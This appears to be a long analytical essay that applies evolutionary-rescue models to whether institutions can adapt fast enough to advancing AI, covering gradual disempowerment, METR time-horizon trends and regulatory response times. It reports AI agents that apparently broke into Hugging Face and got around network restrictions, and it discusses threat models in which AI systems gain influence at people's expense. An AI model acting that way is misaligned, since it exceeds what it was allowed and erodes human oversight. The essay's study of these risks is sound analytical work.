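Pathogens usually evolve faster than their hosts because their generations are shorter and their populations larger. If an infection passes to a new host every two weeks and the host breeds once a year, selection can act on the pathogen during 26 rounds of infection per host generation. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a disturbed world* notes that when evolution rescues a species, the species it feeds on can decline.

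Rabbits in Australia faced a virus that evolved along with them. In 1950, scientists released the myxoma virus to control the rabbits, and the original strain killed more than 99% of those it infected. Less lethal strains became common within a few years, because a rabbit that survived longer gave mosquitoes more time to spread the virus. The rabbits evolved resistance more slowly. After several epidemics, researchers exposed wild rabbits to a standard strain that had killed about 90% of unselected rabbits, and it killed only about a quarter of them. In later decades, the virus evolved ways to overcome some of this resistance.

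The rabbits persisted even though the virus evolved faster, partly because selection on the virus favoured transmission rather than killing. The case only partly fits the strict definition of rescue, because the rabbits adapted but the stress also eased as the virus became milder. The tests with a standard strain separate these two changes, but they do not show whether the rabbits would have disappeared without resistance.

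A pathogen spreads less easily as its hosts become scarce, and it may die out before they do unless it can live in another species. A competitor gains food and space as the other species declines, so its pressure does not ease in the same way.

Sometimes the population that needs rescue is the pathogen. Uecker and colleagues describe an experiment in which viruses that infect bacteria were gradually warmed along with their hosts, which harmed the viruses much more than the bacteria. The viruses lasted longer when the researchers prevented the bacteria from evolving. When the bacteria could evolve, the viruses had to adapt to the heat and to new bacterial defences at the same time.

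A slower-evolving host can improve its odds by combining defences. In a 2024 experiment, viruses had more difficulty adapting to a new bacterial host when they had to overcome several resistance mutations. This protection is weaker if some hosts have only one of the defences, because the virus can then acquire the mutations it needs one at a time, as bacteria can when a drug dose rises gradually.

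## Whether institutional change can count as rescue

AI systems can take over work and decisions much as a competing species takes over food and space. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose that competition without a war or a sudden takeover. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do the work better or more cheaply, the need for people disappears, along with much of the pressure to keep them satisfied. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't. People might eventually be unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

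The comparison with evolution is a little older. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), drawing on *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that the conditions for natural selection apply to AI systems, and that selection tends to favour traits that expand the systems' influence at people's expense. One example is an AI system that helps developers build a more capable successor they understand less well.

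Human genes change far too slowly to help, so any rescue would have to come from institutional adaptation, meaning changes in the rules, organisations and practices people use to respond to a threat. Whether this could count as rescue depends on what is declining, whether it would disappear without adaptation, and whether the adaptation is heritable in any useful sense.

### What is declining

Biologists count individuals, but population size may be the wrong measure of rescue for humans. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their influence over civilisation's direction.

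Income has a similar problem. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities. Labour's share of US output has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If it fell to 30% while the economy quadrupled, workers' total income would still double. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and incomes fall in absolute terms. But by then people may already have lost the influence needed to stop it, much as a population can still be growing after it has passed an evolutionary tipping point.

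The share of decisions that people make is a flawed measure of their influence, because it counts trivial decisions along with important ones. A city that lets software time its traffic lights hands over thousands of decisions a day but loses little influence, provided the council can still change the software's goals or switch it off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets out a framework in which humanity keeps control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a measure closer to this kind of control, on a scale from 0 to 1: people's practical ability, through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI.

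A single score for humanity's total influence still doesn't show who holds it. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the most convincing versions of their scenario either depend on misaligned AI systems, roughly those that don't do what people want, or end with power concentrated among a few humans. In the second case, humanity's total influence might hardly fall while most people lose theirs.

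In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett questions whether a decline in relative power is bad. He points out that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution and that people generally don't regret it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economy that replaced the aristocrats still needed human workers, and Kulveit and colleagues are worried about one that doesn't. In any case, Barnett's objection concerns whether a rescue would be desirable, which is a separate question from whether one will happen.

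### How far it can fall

Low influence is analogous to a small population, not to extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it.

The decline might stop by itself even if institutions didn't adapt, like that of a herd that has outgrown its pasture. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the decline worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a society is unlikely to slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

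The comparison with the herd is imperfect, because grass grows back on its own, whereas resistance stops the decline only if it changes what institutions do. Resistance is therefore a possible form of adaptation, not evidence that adaptation is unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict but doesn't establish who would win. His stronger point may be that conflict can abruptly reverse a trend, which casts doubt on any forecast based on a steady rate of decline.

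The equivalent of the critical size would be a level of influence below which recovery is unlikely, but nobody has measured one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Kulveit and colleagues made finding such thresholds a research priority. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how one might arise. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement to save time, its people lose some of the expertise and standing they need to contest the next decision, so bypassing them again looks more sensible. This resembles an extinction vortex, except that expertise is lost instead of genetic variation.

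A share also differs from a population in a way that matters for the condition for rescue. A population can start at 10,000 times its critical size, but nobody can start with more than 100% of control. If people need at least 10% to have any hope of recovery, their margin is ten at most. Suppose that adaptation can stop the decline but not win back lost ground, so that g is zero. The total loss is then r/λ, and rescue requires

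r/λ < ln(1/critical share)

This follows from the rescue condition and is not a published result. The table applies it to a share that starts at 100% and initially falls by about 10% a year. The figures are illustrations, not estimates.

| Critical share | Largest tolerable r/λ | The rate of decline must halve at least every |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 5 years |
| 30% | 1.2 | 8 years |
| 10% | 2.3 | 16 years |
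| 1% | 4.6 | 32 years |

A very large population can persist even if it adapts many times more slowly than it declines, but institutions can adapt that slowly only if the critical share is tiny. Delay also means they must adapt faster later. If institutions do nothing for the first five years, the share falls to about 61%. With a critical share of 30%, the rate of decline must then halve every five years instead of every eight.

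### Selection and learning

Institutions pass on written rules, training and habits to new staff, and other organisations copy them. In Ramsayer and colleagues' experiment, the bacteria were still resistant after a day without the drug. A comparable test for a safety rule would be whether it still works after a quiet period, once the people who wrote it have left.

These rules can change through selection, when organisations with bad rules fail and make way for others, or through learning, when existing organisations revise their rules. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave the classic argument for selection in 1984. Customers, investors and courts favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Stable routines make this easier, so the organisations that survive tend to be the ones that are hard to change. Reorganising is also dangerous, because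 a firm that changes its basic structure loses some of its reliability while it learns the new one. Hannan and Freeman called this resistance to change structural inertia. They argued that organisations often change more slowly than their surroundings, not that they never change. Later researchers gave more weight to changes within existing organisations.

The difference affects how fast change spreads. Suppose 20 of 100 firms have a rule that protects them from some threat. If 10% of the other firms fail each year and new firms copy the survivors at random, it takes 14 years for half the firms to have the rule and about 34 years for 90% to have it. If no firms fail and 10% of those without the rule adopt it each year, the times are 5 and 20 years. Selection is slower because most of the survivors that new firms copy at first also lack the rule.

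Selection also requires many organisations. A country has only one national legislature, so learning is nearly the only way for such an institution to adapt.

Selection may also work against rescue. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and officials who resist handing work to AI to lose out eventually to those who don't. Selection among firms would then spread practices that reduce human influence, even though each firm would be adapting successfully. Similarly, *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XVII. Response to climate change* reports simulations in which evolution made it harder for a population to persist, an outcome that theorists call evolutionary suicide.

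In the past, a culture that badly harmed the people who carried it tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems could remove this limit by keeping a harmful culture going without many human followers. The change might begin with people rather than independent machines. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that human workers will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the most productive teams are those in which people hand over their judgement, the teams' output could drift from human values while humans are still nominally doing the work.

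Learning quickly doesn't help if nobody knows what to learn. Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, says he knows of no good proposal either. Fast mutation had the same limit in Wahl and Campos's model. Institutions have one advantage, because people can search for a solution deliberately, whereas mutation is random.

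Culture seems to change faster than bodies. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in objects such as arrowheads, pots and longhouses with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. Over a single year the typical changes were close, at 2.2% for the objects and 1.4% for the animals, but over 1,000 years they were about 42% and 6%. Perreault says it is unclear whether the result extends to institutions or political structures. A change in the width of a pot also need not be an improvement, so these rates don't measure how fast culture adapts.

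### Acting before the decline

Selection can't favour a variant for being useful in the future, but people can write a rule for a threat that hasn't arrived yet. In the models, this appears to be a large advantage. In the earlier example with a heritability of 0.25, the population fell 12.6-fold after a sudden change. If the same adaptation had started four generations before the change, the population would have fallen only 3.4-fold, and with a head start of eight generations, 1.6-fold. With 16 generations, it would not have declined at all. No species could do this, because selection would keep pulling the trait back to the old optimum until the environment changed. An institution can start adapting as soon as enough people agree that the threat is real, though getting them to agree may be the hard part.

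Fogarty and Kandler (2020), in *The fundamentals of cultural adaptation*, compare practices that already exist when the environment changes with practices that someone invents in response. They calculate that, in a population of 1,000, a practice that people are 1% more likely to copy after the change has a 38% chance of taking over if it was already present at some unknown frequency, but only a 1% chance if one person has just invented it. The new invention would need a copying advantage of about 62% to have the same chance as the existing practice. It is therefore worth keeping even mediocre alternatives in use before anyone needs them. In the model, however, people copy one another one at a time, whereas a government can sometimes impose a new rule on everybody at once, which removes most of the new rule's disadvantage.

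Foresight can also speed up a decline. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to invest in the human skills it requires, so those skills may start to disappear before AI can do the task.

Rescue requires a decline, so the definition excludes the best outcome, in which institutions act early enough to prevent one. Prevention is even harder to prove than rescue because there is no recovery to observe.

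### Three positions

On the strict view, rescue requires genetic change, so institutional change is closer to plasticity. Most biologists use the words this way. *Adaptive and nonadaptive plasticity in changing environments* classes learning as plasticity, and therefore as non-heritable, and *Avoiding extinction under nonlinear environmental change* treats plasticity as an alternative route to survival. Even Fogarty and Kandler, who model populations saved by culture, call the result "cultural rescue" and distinguish it from evolutionary rescue.

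The best argument for the strict position is that the evidence is about genetic change. If a firm's new policy counted as rescue, people might assume that results about mutation rates and heritability apply to it, which nobody has shown. Calling something plasticity also doesn't make it unimportant. *Plasticity-Mediated Persistence in New and Changing Environments* cites an estimate that great tits would be 500 times as likely to go extinct under climate change without plasticity.

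The objection is that a law can outlast everyone who voted for it, whereas a bird's adjustment to a warm spring is lost when the bird dies. Fogarty and Kandler give the example of warm clothing, which people probably began to use extensively when they moved into Europe some 500,000 to 600,000 years ago. At least some important genetic adaptations to cold became common there only in the last 8,000 years. Clothing protected people for that long because each generation taught the next, which looks a lot like inheritance.

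The broad position is that any transmitted variation under selection qualifies. Its best argument is that selection needs only variation, transmission and differences in success, none of which has to involve DNA. Anyone who accepts that natural selection applies to AI systems has little reason to deny that it applies to institutions.

The models show that it can work. Fogarty and Kandler start with 1,000 people, one of whom has a practice that makes death less likely in a harsh new environment. The population declines and then recovers as others copy the practice, which gives the usual U-shaped curve. On average, it grows once the share of people with the practice exceeds

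r/(q + r)

where r is the increase in the risk of death under the old practice and q is the reduction under the new one. In their example, r is 0.003 and q is 0.005, so the population starts to grow when 37.5% of people have adopted it.

Brakes, Dall and Townley (2025), in *Cultural processes and demography*, simulated declining animal populations in which adults could learn a better way to forage from one another. For barn swallows, raising the survival of adult learners by less than 10% could be enough to turn decline into growth. For Douglas squirrels, even doubling the survival of juvenile learners was not enough. How quickly the practice spreads also matters. By their formula, a practice that starts with 1% of the population spreads to more than half of it in seven rounds of learning if copying is very strong, and in 48 if it is weak.

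But people copy what is popular and what prominent people do, not only what works, so a harmful practice can spread without any of the advantages a gene would usually need. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* warns against treating culture as "another class of gene", and adds that conformity can preserve old habits and hinder adaptation to new conditions. Institutions raise a further difficulty because much of their change is deliberate. If rescue required selection, a government that worked out the right answer and adopted it would not count.

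The formal position is that only the race between two rates carries over to institutional change. Once λ is known, the derivation of the rescue condition doesn't depend on genes. It requires a quantity that shrinks, a process that steadily removes the cause of the decline, and a level too low for recovery. If a measure of human influence behaved this way, the same arithmetic would apply.

This claim is modest and probably correct, but it is too broad. It would include a start-up that cuts its costs before its cash runs out and a plant population in a drought that gradually eases. Anyone using the formal position must therefore still require that adaptation caused the recovery. Biologists can also calculate λ in advance from heritability and the strength of selection, but nobody can do this for a parliament, which may do nothing for ten years and then change the law in a week.

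### Four cases

| Case | Strict | Broad | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm rewrites its security rules after a breach | No | No, unless selection then spreads the rules | Yes, if attacks were ruining the firm and the rules reversed this |
| Badly run firms fail and the survivors' rules spread | No | Yes, if the industry was dying out and recovers | Yes, on the same condition |
| Human numbers hold steady while human control shrinks | No | No | No |
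| An institution survives in name after handing its decisions to AI | No | Perhaps, for the organisation | Not for human control |

The firm that rewrites its rules has learned something, but most breaches don't threaten to close a company, and in those cases the change doesn't count as rescue under any of the positions. If this breach did threaten to close the firm, the formal position gives the most sensible answer, which is that the firm was rescued, because it was failing and survived by changing. The broad position rejects this because only one firm was involved, but that seems to miss what anyone would want to know, which is whether the change saved the firm. It would still be worth checking whether the firm survived because the attackers had gone elsewhere.

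When badly run firms fail, the process is much closer to natural selection, and the broad position fits well. But the firms that failed were not rescued, so "rescue" can apply only to the industry. Better rules can also spread through an industry that is disappearing, as when the number of firms falls from 100 to ten and nine of those ten have the better rule. The result also depends on the survivors' rules. If those firms survived by removing people from their decisions, the industry may recover while human influence falls further.

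Kulveit and colleagues worry most about the case in which human numbers hold steady while people lose control. None of the positions would count this as a rescue, because the population never declined and human control is still declining. A biologist who followed the strict position and counted people would find nothing wrong, which is a good reason not to rely on that position here, even though it suits beetles. Recovery wouldn't require people to regain all their former control, or to have as much as AI systems do. Their influence would only need to stop falling while they could still use it.

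The institution that survives in name resembles the bacterial partnership that Melero-Jiménez and colleagues studied, in which total cell counts recovered although one partner had disappeared. On the broad position, this could count as a rescue, since the organisation changed its practices and persisted. But if the concern is human control, the organisation's survival is irrelevant. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a whole political system in this condition, where people keep their votes and formal authority but lose all real power.

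An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a board that approves every recommendation an AI system makes has considered each one and agreed, or can no longer judge them, because the minutes would look the same. One check would be to have the board occasionally decide some cases without the system and see whether it still can.

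## How fast institutions adapt compared with AI systems

Laws and organisations can protect people from AI only if they change fast enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies setting the pace of AI development, compares AI and politics to the hobbits and Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*. Treebeard is a talking tree who needs a full day to say hello to another tree, and the hobbits can hardly get him to act in time to defend his forest from an army.

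The pessimistic argument behind this comparison has four steps:

1. AI capability grows at a fast, measured pace.
2. Institutions respond more slowly.
3. The gap between the two therefore widens.
4. Beyond some gap, institutions can't recover.

Researchers have fairly good data on how fast AI improves at certain kinds of work, and they can tell from the dates of laws and company decisions how long some institutions took to respond. Nobody has comparable data on how far institutions can fall behind AI before the gap is too large. Whether the gap widens at all depends on how one measures it.

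### How fast AI improves

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled people on each task and fits a curve that predicts a system's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. It measures difficulty, not how long the system runs, since AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

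METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) then re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time at 89 days on data since 2024. Later readings are closer to four months. These differences compound quickly, as they do over 18 months:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in time horizon |
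|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.6 | 6-fold |
| 4 months | 4.5 | 23-fold |
| 89 days | 6.2 | 71-fold |

Researchers know how fast AI time horizons are growing better than they know how long the horizons are now. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

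The longest time horizons are the least certain because few of METR's tasks are that long, and METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its original tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers nearly 15 months of progress.

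The tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can usually score the answers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use and found similar exponential trends, though the time horizons differed widely.

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI later found a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

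The steady pace of AI improvement may be starting to increase. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the figure as 1.9 times the earlier pace on Anthropic's own index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considers that share very uncertain.

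The best public score on Epoch's index rose by 12.5 points in the ten months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. If the whole frontier had accelerated that much, the index would be rising by about 27 points a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites economists who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the gain.

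Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The first step of the pessimistic argument holds for well-defined technical tasks, but it is too early to say that progress on Epoch's index is accelerating again.

### Straight lines and exponentials

METR's time horizon grows exponentially and Epoch AI's index grows linearly, but both describe much the same progress. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizons before comparing them with other measures, which turns the exponential curve into a roughly straight line. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. The index rises 14 or 15 points a year, so by that rule the horizon would double about three times a year, or once every four months.

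What institutions seem to need depends on the choice of scale. Suppose AI systems' task horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months. Each year, one institution learns to handle systems that score 15 index points higher than before, while another learns to handle tasks that are seven hours longer.

| Year | Index points gained | Time horizon | Horizon the "seven hours a year" institution can handle | Its shortfall |
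|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 64 hours | 15 hours | 49 hours |
| 3 | 45 | 512 hours | 22 hours | 490 hours |

Each institution improves by a constant amount every year on its own scale. The one that gains 15 index points a year keeps up indefinitely, while the other keeps up for a year and then falls too far behind to catch up, as a species does when the optimum it is tracking moves faster and faster.

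Neither scale is inherently the right one. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that AI capability has no scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for warming. Without such a scale, whether progress looks exponential depends as much on the measure as on the AI.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (William Fithian, 2026) shows that the problem exists even within METR's data. It uses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people need to complete it. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

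For institutions, the right scale is the one that tracks harm. Harm might follow the horizon if each extra hour of unsupervised work let AI displace about as much human work as the last. It might follow the index if each doubling of the horizon created about as many new dangers as the one before. It could also follow neither, staying low until AI can do a particular thing, such as breaking into a power grid's control systems, and then jumping. Nobody has measured which pattern is closest, and it probably differs between kinds of harm.

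One way to avoid the problem is to measure the gap in time. If a rule takes effect 18 months after the systems that prompted it, it is 18 months late on any scale. An institution that is always 18 months late is slow, but it isn't falling further behind, much as a population can follow a moving optimum at a steady lag. The third step of the argument therefore doesn't follow from the first two without a further premise, either that delays are getting longer or that AI advances do more harm during each delay than during the last.

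### How long institutions take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to take effect in August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The first of these duties are now due to take effect more than six and a half years after the proposal.

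Part of the same law took effect faster. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, lawmakers added such rules, and developers' first duties under them began in August 2025, less than three years later. It probably helped that a bill was already going through the legislature when the need became obvious.

Illinois has been quicker. Its governor signed SB 315, a law on the most capable AI models, in July 2026, and its audits begin about 18 months later, in 2028. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will double 4.5 times in that period. The 18 months exclude the time legislators took to notice the problem and write the bill.

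AI companies can act much faster. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 18 August, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in part of its training, Axios reported. After another agent got around network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models within five days, according to the Press Trust of India.

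The table compares these delays on the assumption that the horizon keeps doubling every four months:

| Response | Time taken | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause after the September incident | 5 days | 0.04 | 3% |
| OpenAI's pause after it identified its agents in the Hugging Face break-in | 4 weeks | 0.2 | 17% |
| Illinois law, from signature to audits | 18 months | 4.5 | 23-fold |
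| EU AI Act, from coming into force to high-risk duties | 40 months | 10 | 1,000-fold |

These responses differ in more than speed. OpenAI's pauses were temporary, covered only its own systems and came after the damage. By early December it had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*, 2026). The laws are slow, but they also apply to covered companies that would rather not pause.

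A law can also be out of date by the time it takes effect. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, criticises many American proposals for treating AI as a static technology, because their definitions may not capture later models. Independent checks are developing slowly too. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), evaluators such as METR still depend on company policy for access, while audit requirements take shape in state laws, agreements with the White House and debates in Congress.

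The second step of the argument therefore holds for legislation but not for some company decisions. A handful of dates aren't enough to tell whether institutions are getting slower or faster. No one has compiled a consistent series of response times, partly because it is hard to say when a response should have started. For the EU, one could reasonably count from the 2021 proposal, the release of ChatGPT or the first serious harm.

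### Patching software

Computer security has better data on how fast defenders and attackers act. When a software maker discovers a flaw, it releases a patch. Attackers can study the patch to find the flaw, so every organisation using the software has to install the patch before someone attacks.

The security company Mandiant, in *How Low Can You Go? An Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (2024), estimated how long after a patch attackers took to exploit a flaw:

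| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |

Organisations patch more slowly than this. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited. About 85% remained open after 30 days, and about 8% after a year. At the attackers' 2018–2019 pace, organisations would have fixed somewhat more than half of these flaws before the average attack, but at the 2023 pace they would have fixed hardly any. The comparison is rough because the two companies studied different sets of flaws.

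The fall to five days is also less certain than it looks, because Mandiant left out 15 outliers that would raise the 2023 average to 47 days. Attackers exploited 97 of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 data before a patch existed. These figures are three years old, and more capable AI may have shortened the times since then. But most of the recorded decline came before AI systems could do much hacking by themselves, so AI is unlikely to have caused it.

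If attackers need 5 days to exploit a flaw and the typical organisation needs 55 to patch it, the organisation is exposed for 50 days. If AI makes attackers twice as fast, exposure rises only to 52.5 days. If it instead makes patching twice as fast, exposure falls to 22.5 days. Once attackers need almost no time, speeding them up further adds little exposure, but each day saved on patching still removes a day of it. However fast attackers become, exposure to a flaw with an available patch can't last longer than organisations take to install the patch.

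Attackers can still gain in other ways. AI could find more flaws, and an organisation is no better off with twice as many flaws if each is exposed for half as long. Attackers could also use AI to find more flaws before the software maker does, and quick patching doesn't help until a patch exists. To know whether AI helps attackers or defenders more here, researchers would need to count the flaws each side finds as well as the days each flaw stays exposed.

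The patching record is also evidence against the last step of the pessimistic argument. By 2023, defenders had fallen behind attackers on Mandiant's main measure, yet banks and hospitals continued to run on software. Firewalls, backups and staff who notice strange behaviour all limit the damage when patching fails. An institution can survive for years while being slower than its attackers, provided each failure is small enough to repair.

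### When the gap is too large

The last step of the argument is that some failures would not be repairable. The rescue condition shows where failure becomes irreparable for a population. For institutions facing AI, the critical level of influence is unknown. Nobody has measured how much influence people lose for each index point or doubling, or how quickly changes in rules and practices reduce that loss.

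Response time alone doesn't measure how fast an institution adapts, because it leaves out how much the response reduces the danger. A law that takes 18 months may remove most of a danger or almost none of it.

There are forecasts but no measurements, and some of the forecasts look only months ahead. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or a government will be overthrown. Mother Jones describes the idea of a government overthrow that soon as an outlier view even among people who worry most about such risks. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks it possible but unlikely that people will lose control of the future during 2027.

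If Christiano is right, Illinois's audits will start too late to matter, but if the danger is ten years away, an 18-month delay looks manageable. Much of the disagreement about whether institutions are fast enough is therefore about how soon the damage could become permanent.

### Capability and use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people should watch how AI is used instead of what it can do in tests. A new model can appear in months, but companies need years to build products around it, retrain staff and change how they work. Where mistakes are dangerous, they also have to show that the AI is safe. Institutions that followed this advice would be responding to AI use, which spreads at a pace closer to their own.

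Data from inside the AI companies partly support this. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, which would put AI in everyday research about 20 months behind its benchmark results. Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies.

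The difference may come from work that is hard to specify or score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and AI did worse on those that needed judgement. METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

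Even so, AI systems' everyday performance is improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The October rate on the longer tasks was higher than the March rate on the shorter ones. This suggests that the length of task AI can handle at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months, though researchers may also have changed which tasks they handed over.

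The main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a few users are enough to cause some harms. A criminal group doesn't have to retrain a workforce, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside the company that developed them. AI companies also adopt AI very quickly. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September.

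Slow adoption of AI gives institutions more time to deal with changes in jobs, courts and public services, where people lose influence only as many organisations hand work over to AI. It gives much less protection against cyberattacks or loss of control inside an AI company. It can also delay defences, because a hospital that is slow to replace its clerks with AI may be just as slow to let AI fix its software.

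### Using the head start

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, is an early framework for institutional responses to AI. Controlling who develops and uses AI is difficult, and restrictions on the systems themselves work less well as a capability becomes cheaper and more developers acquire it, so society also has to adapt. The paper divides the possible measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. Against AI-assisted fraud, for example, a government could punish misuse, banks could check payments more carefully, and insurers could compensate victims.

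Helen Toner argued in 2025 that a new capability usually appears first in a few expensive systems and becomes widely available later, when others reproduce it more cheaply. She calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. Defenders can use it to prepare while only a few companies control the capability.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Its index suggests that the lag varies. Kimi K3, an open model released in July 2026, scored 157 points, a level that a closed model had first exceeded 4.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2, released a month before Kimi K3, lagged by about seven months. Each score is uncertain by two or three points in either direction, which is equivalent to around two months of progress.

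A four-month buffer is long enough for organisations to install many urgent patches, if software makers learn of the flaws at the start. It is far too short for a law like Illinois's, so much of the adaptation has to happen before the buffer begins.

Encryption is an encouraging example of early preparation. In 2016, the US standards agency NIST began looking for encryption methods that a future quantum computer couldn't break, and it published the first standards in 2024. Mowshowitz reports that in early December 2026, eight technology companies and the US government urged a rapid switch to such methods after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The switch could still take organisations years, but they don't have to wait eight more years for a standard.

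Toner's buffer has two weaknesses. It protects against people who have to wait for a cheaper copy of a capability, but not against the company that has it first or the AI systems it runs. The buffer also starts when the capability first exists, which may be months before the public hears of it. Defenders who learn of a model only at its release have lost part of their buffer, and companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

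### Faster institutions

AI could also speed up institutions. It can already search for flaws, draft rules and summarise thousands of comments on a bill. But the gain depends on how much of the process AI can shorten. If drafting and analysis account for three months of an 18-month process and AI makes them ten times faster, the whole process still takes more than 15 months, because elections, negotiations and notice periods take as long as before. Patching software should benefit more because it has more technical steps that AI could shorten.

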